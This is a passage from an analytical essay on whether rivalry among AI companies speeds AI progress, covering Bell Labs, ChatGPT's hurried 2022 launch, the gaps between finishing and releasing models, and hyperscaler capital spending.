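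Good structures may even have arrived later because of the race. Improving a rushed structure usually means growing a new crystal and starting almost from scratch. In Hill and Stein's example, a scientist who spends six months instead of a year produces a blurrier structure, and somebody else then needs a full year to produce the sharper one. In the archive, the first improvement came an average of 3.1 years after the original, and the best version after 4.1 years. Drug design needs sharp structures, and about 35% of structures from ordinary labs fall short of a common threshold for it. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion redoing structures since 1971.

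### Bell Labs and the monopoly that paid for it

The best-known argument that monopoly helps innovation comes from telephones. In 1956, AT&T's Bell System controlled 98% of the long-distance telephone facilities in the United States and 85% of the local ones, and made over 90% of the equipment. Regulators tied its permitted profits to its investment. Its research arm, Bell Labs, employed 6,000 people in 1950, and its scientists invented the transistor, the solar cell and the laser. Bell did so much basic research because its business was so large that it expected discoveries in almost any science to eventually be useful somewhere in the company. A company that expects to lose its customers to a rival within a few years has much less reason to fund such research.

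But Bell made poor use of what it discovered. When federal regulators investigated in 1934, they found that it controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of them. The government sued in 1949 to break up the company, and the two sides settled in 1956 with a consent decree, a court-approved agreement. Bell kept its telephone monopoly, but it had to stay out of other industries and license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free.

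*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compared how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents that Bell didn't own. In the first five years, citations to Bell's patents rose by 17%, or about 1,000 citations. Start-ups and individual inventors cited them 32% more, and large, established companies only about 6% more. At the old rate, the extra citations would have taken about another ten months to accumulate. *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation* estimates a 7% rise from the same decree, or about four months of citations at the old rate.

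The whole increase came from outside telecommunications. Bell's telephone companies kept buying equipment from Bell's own factory and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so inventors could use the patents but had nobody to sell telephones to. In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also find the increase only in other markets, and describe it as lasting. Bell built on its own patents less than before and moved its research towards telephones.

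The decree hardly changed competition in telephones, so it is mainly evidence about sharing ideas. It shows that a monopolist's patents had been holding back smaller inventors. But the patents were valuable because Bell had paid for the research behind them, and we can't tell from the decree whether competing telephone companies would have invented the transistor earlier or later than Bell did.

Similarly, in 2017, researchers at Google, whose search business faced little competition, published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI then built its GPT models on it. Much of the speed of AI progress since then has come from rivals developing an idea that a dominant company had funded and made public.

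### Where frontier AI fits

In frontier AI, a few companies with similar abilities learn from one another quickly and expect a very large prize. The 4.2% estimate for Intel probably doesn't apply to them, because it depends on customers owning a product that lasts. Most people and companies pay for AI by the month or by use. An AI monopolist would keep collecting that revenue from an old model, so the replacement effect would give it a strong reason to release new ones more slowly. AI sales are also growing much faster than PC ownership did in the 1990s, which is another reason to expect rivals to innovate faster than a monopolist.

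The evidence on spillovers is harder to apply. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, easy copying makes competition more effective at speeding up an industry. In Goettler and Gordon's model, too much copying removes the reason to lead. Goettler and Gordon's model fits AI better in one respect, because leading AI companies keep spending heavily on research while they are ahead. If spillovers between AI companies are moderate, the 11% advantage of two rivals over a monopolist is a rough guide. Two rivals would then take about four and a half years to reach a level of AI that a monopolist would reach in five. If spillovers are as high as they were between Intel and AMD, the gain from competition could be smaller or negative. MIRI estimates that developers match existing capabilities with 16 to 60 times less compute each year, which suggests that spillovers are high.

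The size of the expected prize may matter more than any of this. When Goettler and Gordon remove spillovers from their model, a leader can stay ahead permanently, and the industry innovates extremely fast while the two companies compete for the lead. Innovation slows only after one of them gives up, but over the full 75 simulated years the industry innovates more slowly than it does with spillovers. For AI timelines, only the early stage may matter, since the industry could build transformative AI before any company drops out. AI companies that believe a lead would be permanent would behave as if they were in this stage, even if their rivals could catch up.

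The protein results apply most directly to release dates. AI developers, like the biologists, sometimes have a nearly finished result and know that a rival may publish first. If competition shortened the time between training a model and releasing it by 20%, a three-month wait would shrink by about 18 days. This would shorten the deployment timeline but leave the capability timeline almost unchanged.

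AI companies raise money differently from these industries. Intel and AMD paid for research largely out of sales, and Bell paid for it out of regulated telephone revenue, so higher prices could lead directly to more research. AI companies can spend more than they earn because investors expect large returns. That weakens Schumpeter's argument for monopoly, since a company with thin margins can still afford research as long as investors keep paying. Rivalry could then speed up AI mainly by making investors willing to spend more, an effect that studies of processors, proteins and telephones could not detect.

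## ChatGPT's launch and its rivals' response, 2022–2023

People who think rivalry speeds up AI usually start with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Within five months Microsoft had agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, and Google had rushed out a chatbot and merged its two main AI labs. OpenAI seems to have hurried the launch because it feared rival chatbots, and the launch then made other companies hurry. The first effect is fairly easy to date, but dating the second requires knowing what Google, Anthropic and OpenAI itself would otherwise have done in 2023.

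### Thirteen days

During 2022 OpenAI was testing a new model, GPT-4, which it planned to release in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. In mid-November executives told staff to put out a chatbot in two weeks instead. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot that ran on an improved version of GPT-3, and OpenAI released it as ChatGPT thirteen days after the order. This account comes from Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a reprint of a New York Times column from February 2023. Its anonymous sources said the plan changed because some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first and because an early release would bring in feedback for improving GPT-4.

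In a 2026 report reprinted by Inside Retail, Reuters named the rival as Anthropic. Rumours that the company was working on a chatbot had reportedly led Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to order a competing product as fast as possible. Until then, OpenAI had considered launching its assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

Other accounts put less weight on rivals. Forbes, quoted in Willison (2025), reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on more specialised products, but changed course when image generators such as Stable Diffusion took off and the specialised products failed to catch on with its own staff. Two of the researchers involved, Kim and Fedus, remember some colleagues wanting to wait for something more polished. They say in techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024) that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, cast the deciding vote for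 an early release because he and Altman wanted to get AI into people's hands quickly. These accounts can all be true, but only the fear of a rival explains a two-week deadline when a much better model was a few months away.

OpenAI's hurry to launch ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 probably brought its chatbot forward by about three and a half months, since GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. The early launch created no new capability, because OpenAI already had the model.

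Few people at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT. Some staff bet on how many people would try it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that Willison quotes. It reached a million in five days. Two months after the launch, insiders told the New York Times that it had more than 30 million users. The bank UBS estimated 100 million for January alone, according to a Reuters report shared by a commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. UBS used outside data on web traffic, which may explain some of the gap. Instagram took nearly a year to reach 10 million users.

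Serving all these people took many chips, and ChatGPT often ran out of processing power. At a few cents per conversation, it was probably costing OpenAI millions of dollars a week. The reallocation argument predicts this kind of diversion of chips and money, though GPT-4 still came out roughly on schedule.

### The response

By late December Google was reportedly in a "code red". Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later denied having used the phrase but did not deny that someone else had, Fortune (2023) noted. Pichai brought Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into several meetings about AI, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*. Google gave one team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, Quartz reports.

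On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, which ran on its language model LaMDA. Promotional material showed Bard wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in one day. Bard opened to the public in March, about sixteen weeks after ChatGPT.

Microsoft, which had first invested in OpenAI in 2019, announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day after Google announced Bard. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Users soon found that the chatbot would insult and threaten them, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

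In April Google merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind. Each had been training its own large language models, so the merger ended some duplication. Under the reallocation argument, rivalry causes this kind of wasted effort, but here rivalry with another company seems to have reduced it. Of all Google's responses, the merger probably did the most for its frontier research, and not just for its product schedule. The merged lab released the first Gemini models that December. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, Altman in turn declared a "code red" over Gemini (Goldman 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

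Before ChatGPT's launch, Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped in 2022, and Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days that November. In February 2023 Meta released a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers and set up a product group for generative AI. The product group looks like a response to ChatGPT, but LLaMA probably wasn't, because Meta would have had only twelve weeks to plan, train and write up the models. Anthropic released its chatbot, Claude, in March, after talks about raising $300 million.

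### What was already under way

Google had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. LaMDA became famous in 2022 when a Google engineer called it sentient. Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google before running Microsoft's AI division, has called it "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", according to ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT*. Google held it back for fear of embarrassment. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, said Google hesitated because it didn't think the technology was ready to be a product, according to ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*. A Google employee quoted in a news story that Kowatek reprinted thought the public forgave OpenAI more easily because it had "fewer sins to pay for".

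Pichai said in October 2025 that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (NDTV, *We were working on chatbot too*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, though Bard's mistake supports the claim that the product wasn't ready. Some reports had expected a release in May 2023, which would mean Google brought the release forward by about three months, but the May date may itself have been a response to ChatGPT.

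Anthropic's case is better documented. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei decided that summer not to release it because he feared setting off a race. Amodei told Perrigo that the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". He put the delay at roughly six months in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, and said in a podcast interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei* (2026) that "the world probably gained a few months".

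By Perrigo's account, ChatGPT came out about three months after the decision, so Anthropic's restraint gained roughly three months. But if Reuters is right, rumours about the model Anthropic was holding back made OpenAI launch three and a half months early, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. A company that wants to avoid starting a race may therefore have to keep its capabilities secret as well as not sell them.

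The case for much larger models also predates ChatGPT. In 2019 and 2020 researchers at OpenAI, Amodei among them, measured scaling laws, which describe how language models improve predictably with more computing power and data. They studied models that cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train and forecast that the trend would hold for models costing up to $10 billion. In 2022 DeepMind refined these results and found that developers had been training models on too little text for their size. Amodei says that many people inside and outside OpenAI didn't believe the forecast, so the scaling results could justify a billion-dollar training run without convincing people to fund it.

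Some companies, however, made large investments before ChatGPT's launch. FTX, the cryptocurrency firm that collapsed in November 2022, had put $500 million into Anthropic. Microsoft almost certainly began work on the Bing chatbot before the launch too, since the chatbot was running on GPT-4 ten weeks later.

### How long the world would have waited

One view is that ChatGPT's launch brought mass investment forward by a year or more. Most companies that could have released a good chatbot in 2022 had chosen not to. Google worried about its reputation, Anthropic was waiting for somebody else to go first, and OpenAI had shelved its own. The chatbots that people did see had attracted little interest, and one that OpenAI showed at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 got almost no reaction.

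In the argument with Paul Christiano about ChatGPT, Oliver Habryka pointed out that hardly any other lab had copied OpenAI's training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), since GPT-3. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which strengthens his point. According to a later comment in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Microsoft seemed to have trained its Bing chatbot without RLHF, and the result was hardly fit to sell. The claim about Bing's training was only a guess, but if it was right, a company without RLHF might have released a chatbot in 2023 without setting off a boom.

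The other view is that someone would have released a similar chatbot within months. The best evidence is OpenAI's own plan, because it doesn't rely on hindsight. OpenAI intended to release GPT-4 with chatbots in early 2023, and GPT-4 was so much better than the model behind ChatGPT that the public was unlikely to have ignored it. Anthropic had also had Claude for months when ChatGPT launched. DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, so OpenAI and Anthropic weren't the only labs with the method.

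The evidence for a short wait is stronger, at least if OpenAI is still there. Without the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimated wait is about fifteen weeks, until GPT-4. A wait of a year or more is plausible if OpenAI had never existed or had sold GPT-4 only to software developers, but those scenarios concern how much OpenAI mattered rather than the effect of the rivalry.

### From an earlier boom to earlier AI

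An investment boom that starts fifteen weeks early doesn't bring advanced AI fifteen weeks closer, because the labs would have kept building larger models in the meantime. What matters is how much faster they grow once the money arrives. Suppose that the boom raises the growth of effective compute from fourfold to fivefold a year. If it starts a year early, effective compute ends up 1.25 times as large as it would have been, and at fivefold growth a developer gains that much in about seven weeks. In general:

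time gained = time by which the boom came early × (1 − ln(g₀) / ln(g₁))

where g₀ is the yearly growth without the boom and g₁ the growth with it. With g₁ at 5, the formula gives:

| Yearly growth without the boom | Boom 15 weeks early | Boom a year early |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 3× | 5 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 2× | 9 weeks | 30 weeks |

Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, which fits the middle column if growth would have been threefold or fourfold anyway. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because of a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much fiercer. After UBS published its figure for users, a commenter, apparently Habryka, raised an earlier estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%. The same increase would turn 8 to 16 weeks into 12 to 24. Estimates this high require either that the boom came most of a year early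 or that labs would have grown very slowly without it.

Slow growth is implausible over only fifteen weeks, because training compute was already growing about fivefold a year and the leading labs in early 2023 were mostly using chips and money they already had. A few weeks is therefore the more believable estimate for the hurried launch. Growth would probably have slowed over a longer wait. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that frontier models would soon cost about $1 billion to train, and few investors would have paid that for a technology the public had barely noticed. This makes the right-hand column more uncertain and its larger figures more believable, but it applies only if nobody had released a popular chatbot in 2023.

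The formula also assumes that the boom would have been the same size whenever it started. Christiano suspected that the number of people entering the field mattered more than the weeks gained, and Habryka worried most about Google and Microsoft, which seemed less careful than the leaders of the AI labs. The launch only brought Google and Microsoft in early if GPT-4 would have drawn them in anyway. But if they began competing only because of the surprise of ChatGPT and Google's embarrassment over Bard, the launch had a larger effect than the table shows. Nobody has found a way to measure this.

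Regulation might offset some of the speedup. Habryka expected a race between two giant companies to make AI harder to regulate. Another commenter replied that such companies often welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Politicians did start paying attention sooner. Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators, and in July 2023 Amodei told senators that AI capable of "large-scale destruction" could exist as soon as 2025.

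## The gap between building a model and releasing it

When OpenAI hurried out ChatGPT in November 2022, it had already finished training GPT-4, a much better model that the public didn't see until March 2023. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its announcement. Race pressure can shorten that wait without speeding up the building of the model. Because a company can't release a model before it finishes building it, hurrying releases can give the public better AI a few months sooner, but that gain doesn't grow from year to year.

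### Seven models

Companies disclose different milestones, so the gaps below don't all start at the same point. Some start when the company finished training the model, some when its staff began using it, and some when the company first showed results.

| Model | Earliest known date | Public release | Gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Finished training in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 7 months | Documented |
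| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | In training between about January and April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 2–5 months | Training date inferred |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Results shown on 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | Nearly 4 months or more | Documented, but o3 existed before December 20 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | Finished pretraining in early January 2025 | 17 February 2025 | 6 weeks | Documented |
| OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model | Results shown on 19 July 2025 | None planned for "many months" | Unknown | Completion date unknown |
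| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | In staff use from 24 February 2026 | Partners only, from 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks to partners, over 4 months to the public | Documented |
| OpenAI's 2026 mathematics model | Results posted on 6 October 2026 | Unreleased on that date | Unknown | Completion date unknown |

GPT-4 and Grok 3 are the best pair to compare because both gaps start at about the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. OpenAI took seven months to release GPT-4, and xAI, Elon Musk's company, took six weeks to release Grok 3. But xAI was trying to catch up, and a company that is behind reveals little to its rivals by releasing early. Neither company spent the whole gap waiting. After pretraining, developers make a model more capable by training it further on people's ratings and on problems with checkable answers, so a shorter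 gap can also mean faster development.

The training date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained the model nine to twelve months earlier. If he meant the original version, Anthropic released it much sooner after training than the first Claude, which it had deliberately held back. If he meant the October 2024 update, the gap was six to nine months, hardly shorter than for the first Claude.

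The gap is harder to measure for o3, a reasoning model, which is a type of model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI showed o3's test scores months before releasing it, but the version released in April was different from the one tested in December, so some of those four months went into building the model.

The gap probably shrank between 2022 and early 2025, but the evidence is a handful of dates from three companies. Segreto finds in *The Release Clock* that flagship releases have come closer together since GPT-4. That doesn't show that the gap shrank, because a company could launch a model every month and still sell models nine months older than its best.

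When the gap between training and release shrinks, progress looks faster than it is. About 28 months passed between the end of GPT-4's training and the end of Grok 3's pretraining, but only 23 months between their releases. Measuring progress by release dates would have overestimated its speed by about a quarter.

### Why the wait grew again in 2026

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity, though its formal safety policy didn't require these limits. The public still had no access four months after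 staff first used the model.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the reasoning behind giving defenders a new AI model before its general release. This head start lets defenders fix their software while attackers are still using the previous generation, whereas a release to everyone improves both sides together. With inputs based on five models up to Mythos, the paper estimates that the head start lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26, or by about a quarter. The benefit depends on defenders having a better model than attackers, so it would disappear if a rival released an equally capable model to everyone. A company that expects a rival to do so has less reason to delay its own general release.

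Governments have also held models back. In mid-2026 the US government put export controls on Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, and restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to the AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two most advanced models were withdrawn on 12 June and returned on 1 July. Neither measure stopped the companies from developing the next model. Regulation had already delayed releases in Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists 68 delayed or withheld releases there and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation, most often data-protection law.

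Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up. Customers keep the models they already have.

A company may also want to keep its best model for its own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that handing over AI development to its models is speeding up the company's work. AI-led research used about 12% of Anthropic's research computing power during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) examines the document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. It concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is AI that improves AI, and that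 the company expects to lose to rivals without it.

In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and 20% expected companies to release them. One participant expected companies to keep their largest models private and sell cheaper ones trained on their outputs, partly because rivals could train on the outputs of any model on sale. If so, the best public model could be well behind the company's best internal one, even if the company releases every product promptly.

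This motive is easy to overstate, because a company can use a model for research and sell it at the same time. Withholding the model helps only by keeping it from rivals and by saving the chips that customers would use. Using models privately for research may also have brought little benefit by the time of Mythos. Anthropic attributed that model's unusually large gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research, though it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

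The same delay between building and releasing a model leaves the public further behind when progress is faster. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, a four-month delay means the company's newest model was built with about 1.6 times as much effective compute as the newest public one. At thirtyfold growth, it was built with about 3.1 times as much.

### How a release helps build the next model

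Selling a model brings in money for chips. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Compute costs came to 58% of revenue that quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). According to Epoch AI, rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic add computing power faster than the world as a whole.

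But Anthropic could postpone a launch by a few months without running short of money. It had $131 billion on hand when it filed, by Mowshowitz's count, and then raised $81 billion in its November share sale (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Together these cover about a quarter of its roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, so it couldn't meet those commitments without customers.

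Investors respond to evidence of capability, and a company can provide that without releasing a model. OpenAI showed o3's scores four months before releasing it. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model that nobody outside the company could use (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it was pausing releases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's share price is weak evidence, since investors may have feared something worse, but the rise doesn't suggest that they punish every delay.

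Users also provide data. OpenAI launched ChatGPT early partly to gather feedback for GPT-4, and developers learn from customers' failed tasks what to train on next. This benefit is hard to estimate because companies don't disclose how much of their training data comes from customers. A developer that released a model only to cybersecurity partners would get a narrower range of data.

Releasing a model may affect the industry's overall pace mainly by helping rivals. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that other companies can use a public model to automate their research or train their own models on its outputs, which brings advanced AI sooner and shrinks the leader's lead. The essay still favours early release unless the company also slows development and internal use, because a secret lead leaves society less able to understand and react to the technology. Companies might reduce the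 speedup by blocking the use of their models for frontier AI research, which Anthropic has started trying to do.

### When customers take chips from research

Serving customers uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A popular release can increase the share that goes to customers.

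Releasing a model may not take chips from research immediately. In an exchange published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter, one participant argued that research and deployment constantly compete within companies. Another replied that each research team has a compute budget fixed in advance and queues enough experiments to keep its chips busy. If that is right, a sudden rush of users first leads to slow service and usage limits, and research loses chips later, when the company next sets its budgets.

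Larsen and Dean describe an illustrative company that puts 64% of its chips into capabilities research. If the company released a model three months early and serving the new customers cut that share to 54%, software progress would slow by about 7% under Tadepalli's model. By this rough calculation, the company would lose about a week of software progress over the three months.

To make up that week within the following year, it would need about 4% more research chips for the whole year. If two thirds of Anthropic's compute bill in early 2026 went to research, 4% of a year's research compute would have cost about half a billion dollars. A successful frontier model could plausibly earn that much in the extra three months. (The calculation ignores the chips for the next big training run, and the months a company may wait for chips it has paid for.)

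An early release speeds up the next model when a company is short of money and can buy chips with what it earns. This fits OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023 better than it fits them now. An early release delays the next model when the company already has money but can't get more chips, because serving customers then uses chips that experiments need. That looks closer to the situation in 2026. In May, Epoch AI reported on its *AI scaling* page that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. Even when a release slows down the company that makes it, it can speed up the industry if rivals use the model in their own research.

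### Hidden models and race pressure

A longer gap can also make companies hurry more. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can secretly break a shared slowdown, and the other firm doesn't react until the new model is deployed. A longer gap therefore gives the first firm a larger lead. The length of the gap changes the outcome only at intermediate levels of danger, where the firms can sustain a slowdown if the gap is short enough.

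In the model, deployment and disclosure happen together, but Anthropic separated them with Mythos. After six weeks, Anthropic published test results that showed rivals what Mythos could do, but the public waited much longer to use it. Publishing an AI's test results without releasing it should therefore ease suspicion between rivals while helping their research less than a release would.

It still gives them some help. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did so to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A rival trying to judge how far ahead Anthropic was would have wanted much the same information.

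## The spending race and the argument that it reallocates effort

Frontier AI depends on capital spending, the money companies put into data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend the most. They rent part of what they build to OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use. Yearly spending by the largest cloud companies has risen more than fivefold since 2021. Whether rivalry speeds up AI depends largely on how much of that rise it caused and how much extra research the money bought.

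### Five years of capital spending

| Year | Largest cloud companies | Alphabet alone | Alphabet's net new debt as a share of its capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $131 billion | $24.6 billion | None |
| 2022 | $159 billion | $31.5 billion | None |
| 2023 | $154 billion | $32.3 billion | None |
| 2024 | $241 billion | $52.5 billion | 2% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $91.4 billion | 35% |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion (guidance) | $195–205 billion (guidance) | Not yet reported |

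The totals up to 2025 come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Vanguard doesn't name the companies it counts, but its 2025 figure matches the one for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. For 2026, Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) adds up what those four companies told investors in October. Alphabet's own figures are from its filings, as listed in edgar.tools' *Alphabet Inc*.

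Spending dipped in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch, and then rose sharply. Epoch AI, which adds Oracle to the group and uses company filings, finds that spending grew 72% a year from spring 2023 to the end of 2025.

The companies used to pay for all this out of their own income, but growth at this pace now depends on lenders and shareholders. According to FactSet (2026), the same five companies' new debt equalled 9% of their capital spending in the 2024 financial year and 32% in the year to mid-2026. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 amount. Epoch AI calculates that cash from operations has grown 23% a year and cash capital spending 70%, which would make the two equal around the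 third quarter of 2026. In that quarter Amazon, Google and Meta did spend more cash than they took in.

### Fear of a rival or expected demand

On an earnings call in July 2024, Sundar Pichai said that for Google the risk of under-investing in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing. His reason was that Google could find other uses for spare data centres. That would be just as true for a company with no rivals, so the remark does not prove there is a race, though people often quote it as proof.

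Building too early costs fairly little. Google says about 65% of its infrastructure spending goes on servers and networking equipment that last six years, and the rest on data centres that last seven to 40 years. Building a year before the demand arrives wastes 12–16% of the money spent, plus financing costs. If AI chips last only three years, as some investors argue, it wastes about a quarter. A monopolist who expected rapid growth might well accept that loss.

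Mark Zuckerberg's reasoning depends more on rivals. In a podcast interview in September 2025, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the greater risk for Meta was to build too slowly and be out of position when superintelligence arrived. A sole developer that built too slowly would earn its profits later, but it would have no rivals to lose its position to. Meta also aims to have "industry-leading levels of compute", a goal that depends on how much its rivals build. By July 2026, however, it was reportedly planning to rent out spare computing power. FactSet infers that Meta's own AI work wasn't using everything it was building, as one would expect if the company had built extra capacity to guard against falling behind.

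Amazon has the strongest case that its spending follows demand. It reported that sales at its cloud business grew 36.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, the fastest growth in 18 quarters. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that spreading the spending over 25 years would be more convenient, but that the opportunity wasn't arriving that slowly. Rivalry still plays a part, because if Amazon were the only supplier, customers would have to wait for it.

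Much of the demand also comes from AI developers that are themselves racing. FactSet names OpenAI and Anthropic as the customers that the cloud companies depend on too heavily. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus, called the market for compute "intensely competitive" and warned that its suppliers might put their own needs first. So Amazon can truthfully explain its spending by demand, but that demand exists partly because Anthropic fears competition from OpenAI.

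The suppliers can't care mainly about beating their rivals, because they sell them computing power they could have kept for themselves. Google has agreed to supply its own AI chips to Anthropic and Meta. SpaceX, whose AI division develops the Grok models, signed deals in 2026 to provide Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029.

The timing of the boom is also hard to explain by fear alone. Microsoft raised its capital spending by 45% in 2023, but Meta and Amazon's cloud business cut theirs, and Google's grew only 2% despite its "code red" over ChatGPT. Large building projects take time, and Platformonomics puts Google's delay at more than a year. In late 2024 Microsoft slowed construction and walked away from data-centre leases while its rivals were speeding up, the opposite of what one would expect in a race, though it dropped its forecast of slower growth a quarter later.

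Expected demand probably explains most of the cloud companies' spending. Fear of rivals better explains spending by Meta and by the labs that rent from the cloud companies. It may also affect when companies raise money. Alphabet sold almost $85 billion of shares in June 2026, and FactSet thinks Alphabet wanted to sell before Anthropic and OpenAI went public and absorbed investors' cash.

### Bidding for researchers

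The rivalry was most obvious in hiring. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence lab. That month Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how common such offers were. In July Google paid $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a start-up that makes coding tools, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. The New York Times reported in August that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years.

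These pay packages are small relative to a lab's spending. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on training models at $4.1 billion. One such package costs about 1.5% of that a year, so higher pay for a few stars hardly reduces what a lab can spend on chips.

High pay hardly increases the number of people who can train a frontier model, at least for a few years. A researcher's move from OpenAI to Meta therefore speeds up the industry only if the researcher gets more chips or brings ideas that Meta lacked. In the longer run, high pay may increase the total by attracting physicists, mathematicians and traders who would otherwise have stayed in their own fields.

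### Where the effort goes

The reallocation argument extends this point from staff to everything else a lab uses. If the supply of chips and researchers is fixed, rivals can only divide it among themselves, and they may divide it badly.

One way they waste it is by duplicating experiments. If three labs wonder whether a new training method works at scale, and none of them publishes the answer, all three have to pay to find out. How much this matters depends on how a lab divides its compute, on which these are the best figures:

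| Company and period | Research and training | Final training runs as a share of that | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half of its compute | – | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | – | $2.7 billion |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | – |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | – |

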